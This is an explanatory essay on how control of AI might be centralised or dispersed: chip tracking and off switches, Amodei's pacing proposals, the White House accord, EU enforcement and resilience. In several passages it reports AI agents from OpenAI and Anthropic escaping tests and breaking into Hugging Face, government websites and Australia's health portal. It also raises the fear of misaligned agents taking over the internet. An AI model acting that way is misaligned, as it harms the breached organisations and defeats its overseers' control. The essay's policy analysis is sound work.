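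Greater government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. 80,000 Hours therefore also suggests giving Congress and independent auditors access to the most capable systems when it is not safe to give everyone access. It also recommends protecting employees who report wrongdoing, training AI to obey the law, and building data centres in several democracies. Hadshar likewise wants more than one branch of government to have the best AI. These measures are easier to defend than full public release, because a few dozen institutions can check one another without giving every terrorist the same tools.

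A powerful person could still remove any of these safeguards that became inconvenient. The safeguards are more likely to last if people adopt them early. Today, no politician or executive can be confident of ending up in control, and nearly all of them would lose badly if a rival did. Each therefore has a selfish reason to support limits that apply to everyone, but that reason will weaken as soon as one of them has a clear lead.

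## Which parts of AI could be centralised and which dispersed?

Limits that apply to everyone could cover some parts of AI and leave others alone. A government could track every advanced chip, for example, while companies compete to train models and hospitals choose which ones to use. Central control would have different effects on different parts, and dispersed control would have roughly the opposite ones:

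| Part of AI | Central control | Dispersed control | Central control reduces the risk of | But raises the risk of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and computing power | An authority tracks chips and can shut down data centres | Anyone can buy chips and run them privately | Secret or reckless projects | An authority that shuts down its rivals |
| Training of the largest models | One project, or a ban | Several competing laboratories | A race in which everyone cuts corners | Exclusive access for a few people |
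| Safety testing | One official tester | Many independent testers | Companies choosing a lenient tester | One blind spot that affects every model |
| Release | An authority decides who gets a model | Each developer decides | Dangerous help for malicious users | Favouritism and weaker outside defenders |
| Everyday use | One regulator writes the rules for all uses | Professions, insurers and buyers set their own | Gaps between one field and the next | Rules that suit no field well |
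| Ownership of the gains | The state collects the money and pays it out | People own shares in AI and computing | Poverty among people who own nothing | Citizens who depend on the state's goodwill |

It helps to judge any of these arrangements by who can overrule the controller and whether society could undo the arrangement after a mistake.

### Tracked chips and an off switch

Computing power is the easiest part of AI to control centrally. Only a few companies can manufacture the most advanced chips, and a data centre with 100,000 of them uses more electricity than 100,000 American homes, so it is hard to hide. MIRI's proposed "off switch" relies on this.

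An authority would first need to know where the chips are. Its computer could send a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so

*greatest possible distance = 300 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2*

A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip smuggled from Texas to China could not answer a computer in Texas that quickly. Inspectors would still have to visit the building to learn what a chip was doing.

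American politicians are already considering such tracking for a different purpose. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in 2025, would require advanced chips for export to include a way to check their location. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists it among three bills that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants Congress to pass. Amodei wants to keep chips away from China. The same equipment could later help to verify a treaty, but China has little reason to accept tracking run by a rival to hold it back. An international switch would need inspectors whom both countries trusted.

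The switch could be an order to cut off a building's power. A more automatic version would give each chip a digital permit that expired after a month unless the authority renewed it, so stolen chips would also stop working. However, the chips that train new models can also run existing ones, so whoever issued the permits could threaten a country's hospitals and banks by shutting down the models they use.

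Dividing the switch among several governments is the obvious protection against abuse, and a great deal depends on how many of them must agree. Suppose five governments each hold a key. In a real emergency, each has an 80% chance of recognising the danger and voting to stop the project. When the project is harmless, each has a 10% chance of voting to stop it anyway, by mistake or to hurt a competitor. If they decide independently, the results are:

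| Votes needed | Chance of stopping a dangerous project | Chance of stopping a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.97% | 41% |
| Three | 94% | 0.9% |
| Five | 33% | 0.001% |

Majority rule does well on both counts, while giving every member a veto would prevent a response to most emergencies. But governments rarely decide independently, and three close allies who each hold a key might all make the same decision.

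A mistaken shutdown would be expensive, but the authority could switch the data centres back on, whereas a takeover or the publication of a dangerous model would be harder to reverse.

The off switch would become harder to use over time. If software efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today will need only about 390 in three years, after eight doublings. Inspectors might be able to watch a few dozen giant sites, but could hardly watch every small data centre. A halt that also stopped research on efficiency could slow the fall in the number of chips needed, but the authority would then have to watch researchers as well as buildings, which is much closer to the police state that Mijic fears. An off switch is therefore better suited to delaying superintelligence by some years than to preventing it forever.

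### Competing laboratories under common limits

Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would keep the competing laboratories but limit how fast they advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued for this limit because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

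Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous ones. Now that researchers have much better models to study, he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, as supervisors do in some banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development. They would need government support, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The democracies would also seek agreements with authoritarian governments, to the extent that anyone could verify compliance.

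In November Amodei followed this with an outline for an American law, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its most original idea is a waiting period before a company that has trained a significantly more capable model could use it to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has begun with 14 days for its own models.

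How much this would slow progress depends on how long each generation of models takes. Suppose that each model does the research for the next one, and that older models achieve nothing useful in the meantime. If a generation takes *g* days and the law adds a wait of *w* days, progress continues at this fraction of its former pace:

*g/(g + w)*

| Time to develop the next model | Pace with a 14-day wait | Pace with a 90-day wait |
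|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 90% | 57% |
| 30 days | 68% | 25% |
| 7 days | 33% | 7% |

The wait would have its largest effect during a runaway acceleration, when people would most need time. With a 90-day wait, a company could go through only about four generations of models a year, however fast its AI worked. Research would slow down less than this suggests, because older models could continue some of it. Companies might also make each generation a larger improvement, or present a series of small improvements as one model. A regulator would therefore need a good measure of what counts as a significant increase in ability.

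According to Parekh, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella supported the first essay within hours, Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not, and Washington called it a hoax. Beijing denounced it as a "Cold War playbook", the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recounts in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026). Goertzel finds much of the worry reasonable but thinks it is mixed with self-interest and elitism. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous but asks why the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

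The charge of self-interest fits Amodei's proposal for export controls, which would hurt Anthropic's Chinese rivals, better than his proposal for a waiting period. A waiting period would burden the leading company most and give companies with weaker models time to catch up. It would therefore help preserve the balance among laboratories that a merger would destroy.

Amodei himself relies partly on competition. He describes a "race to the top" in which recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, which makes those companies more interested in it. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, as Mijic might. But he does not think self-regulation is enough, because a single company's defection could put the public at risk. Competition for recruits might improve the average company and still leave one careless enough to cause a disaster.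 Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic speeds up the AI race by trying to lead it, and considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

Anthropic has delayed training its next model from November until at least January and is moving over 100 more technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei describes these measures and the 14-day wait as experiments, so the company can end them when they become too burdensome. Society should be able to undo a limit that turns out badly, but a limit does little to restrain a company that can lift it alone.

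### Who tests the models, and who can stop them?

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for four layers of control, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring, and an external auditor assesses whether it works. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

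The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start". Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the reports or can punish anyone.

Events earlier that year support this objection. Görgen reports that OpenAI's agents got into websites of two American government agencies and that the company did not notice; researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions. OpenAI learned in August that another agent had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system, but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are planning a standards body of their own, which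 would help decide how companies report such incidents.

An external auditor might catch some of these failures, but a company can choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the European Union and fine developers up to 3% of their yearly sales. Its first targets are OpenAI and Anthropic. Agents from both companies escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests covered security,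 external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which might open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the replies.

Other institutions can check the Commission. Companies can challenge its fines in the EU's courts, and the European Parliament can dismiss the commissioners. The Commission's main weakness is that the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Stanciuc reports that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers doubt that the law covers this. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can regulate a model that anyone can buy but not a more capable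 one that a company uses only for its own research.

In the United States, Anthropic privately circulated a bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have needed a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic then promised to rewrite that wording. A judge is a good check on a government that might use safety as a pretext against a company it dislikes. But a danger that builds over months of training might not look imminent until it is too late to act.

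Amodei's November outline is stricter on all three points. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), government agencies or organisations they license would test every frontier model, and the government could block internal training as well as releases. Officials would have to follow a set procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. States could go further than federal law in most areas, and obeying the law would not protect a company from lawsuits.

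| Measure | Status | Who can stop a dangerous model | Who can overrule that decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary, since September 2026 | The company | Nobody outside it |
| EU's AI Act | In force | The European Commission, except perhaps during research | The EU's courts |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Draft, under revision | A court, at the government's request | A higher court |
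| Amodei's November outline | Proposal | The government, under a set procedure | Courts, if the law follows the usual American practice |

The outline would protect the public most from a reckless laboratory, and the accord would protect it least. Whether Congress will pass anything like the outline is uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but one academic Stanton interviewed expects Trump to veto any regulation. Another thinks some Republicans may now cooperate.

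Several independent teams could test AI models and send every result to a public authority, which would keep the power to act. If one office did all the testing, a mistake in its methods would affect every result, and a corrupt official could hide a dangerous one. The authority should also have to accept evidence from outsiders it has not licensed, since a group like Transluce may find what the official testers miss.

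### Release as a one-way decision

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them, and even an order from the European Commission would not remove copies from private computers. This is a reason for central control over the release of models that could help someone kill very large numbers of people, at least until independent tests show that the danger is small. Developers could still decide for themselves whether to release the vast majority of models.

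Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse. This is cautious, but only Anthropic decides when the filters are good enough. A public authority could make the same decision under tighter limits. It might block a release for 90 days and publish its reasons. The block would then lapse unless the authority produced new evidence. Developers could appeal, and an official who wanted to protect a favoured company would have to justify the block again every 90 days.

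### Professions, insurers and a water court

The case for dispersal is strongest for everyday use of AI. Alex Chalmers makes this case in Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, though he first criticises activists who want communities to own small AI models and govern them directly. He asks which communities would do this and who would speak for them, since the people who attend public meetings are often activists and professionals. Somebody would also have to pay for shared computers, set technical standards and settle disputes between communities.

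Chalmers prefers the tradition of Madison and the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville, in which many institutions each have limited authority and people can appeal from one to another. He also draws on Elinor Ostrom's work on lasting systems for sharing resources. She found that the people who use the resource tend to help govern it and notice violations during their ordinary work, and that overlapping checks tend to keep one failure from ruining the system.

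This would give much of the authority over AI to people who use it in their work. Cancer doctors learn where a diagnostic tool fails by using it on patients, so a central regulator cannot know this in advance. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use an unsafe tool, an insurer could charge more if doctors ignored professional standards, and a hospital could refuse to buy the tool. An AI company would then have to satisfy several organisations, which is harder than capturing a single regulator.

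Chalmers would leave most decisions about AI to professions and other associations. States would coordinate on a few matters that no profession can handle, such as protecting the weights of the most capable models and setting thresholds for dangerous abilities. Irrigation in eastern Spain is organised in a similar way. Farmers' associations share out the water in each canal, and a court in Valencia that has met weekly for at least five centuries settles disputes between them.

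A reader of the essay pointed out that Ostrom's farmers wanted to keep the water flowing, whereas taxi drivers might call self-driving cars unsafe to protect their jobs. Professions would therefore need someone to check them too, such as a court that could demand evidence of harm. Dispersed control over use also works much better when several companies compete to supply the models. If only one company sold a good diagnostic model, a hospital that refused it might harm its own patients, so doctors would probably accept the company's terms. Chalmers concedes that professional bodies cannot end the concentration of power among the few companies that train the best models.

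### Resilience and institutions that keep adapting

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also focus on what happens after a model is released. They expect AI to transform society, but at a speed that depends more on people and organisations than on the models. Their paper builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which two of them compared AI with electricity and the internet.

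Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions as well as preserve them. AI might discover drugs much faster, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They criticise both people who ignore this delay and people who assume nothing can be done about it. They would ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, and how regulators would have to change to allow it.

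Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not rely on keeping AI away from malicious users. They consider resilience the most neglected defence. For biology, the measures they cover include screening DNA orders, monitoring for outbreaks, tracing attacks to their source and strengthening supply chains. Like Buterin's air filters, these measures give nobody new power over AI, and they are useful even if no AI-assisted attack ever comes.

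The main objection is that resilience takes time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow, tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, see established institutions as a source of stability during rapid change. The slowness of hospitals and courts would delay many effects of AI, but not an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory.

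They doubt that such an explosion is close. When they first tested AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. This is good evidence that those agents could not yet replace researchers, but agents that write poor papers may still speed research up by saving human researchers a great deal of work.

The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper goes further in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* and argues that no technical breakthrough will be enough to make AI safe. He thinks that if humanity survives highly transformative AI, either one coalition will monopolise it or it will spread. He considers a monopoly unlikely, because power is part of complex global structures that are hard to overthrow, and even nuclear weapons did not let one country dominate the world in the 1940s. But if AI spreads, some developers will almost inevitably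 be reckless or malicious, and better alignment methods will not make them use AI well. Engineers have made nuclear weapons very reliable, for example, and the remaining danger comes mostly from the people and institutions that control them.

Casper therefore wants governments to build their own expertise, make developers more open and accountable, and prepare for disasters. A commenter replied that alignment is still necessary, just as the world needs secure virus laboratories even though some scientists work in less secure ones. Casper answered that existing alignment methods are more likely than not to be good enough, which MIRI would strongly dispute. Another critic expected the struggle to last a few decades at most, because AI much cleverer than people would then transform the institutions.

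Nuclear weapons also suggest an outcome between monopoly and free spread, since inspectors who track uranium have helped to keep the weapons to a few countries. Inspectors might similarly track chips to limit who can train the largest models, at least for some years, while older models continue to spread. Both the inspections and the defences against older models would need regular changes as AI improved. This is a reason to prefer laws that legislators must review every few years to a permanent settlement written before they know what the AI can do.

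### Who owns the gains?

The most centralised way to share the wealth from AI would be to let AI systems distribute it. *All Watched Over* (2026) notes that Amodei, while stressing his uncertainty, has suggested a future economy in which AI systems aligned with human values decide how to allocate resources. People would find it hard to overrule such a system if it also ran the rest of the economy.

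A public fund would leave the decision with people. Alaska has invested part of its oil income since the 1970s and pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend. But in 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, leaving each recipient with $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Alaskans could at least vote against him at the next election. Citizens would be in a much weaker position if they depended on such a fund for their whole income and their government no longer needed their work or taxes.

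Giving people their own shares in AI companies and data centres would make such cuts harder, but poor people might have to sell their shares. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s. Many sold them cheaply, and a few very rich men ended up owning much of the country's industry. Shares that paid a dividend but that nobody could sell would avoid this, as long as courts could still make the companies pay.
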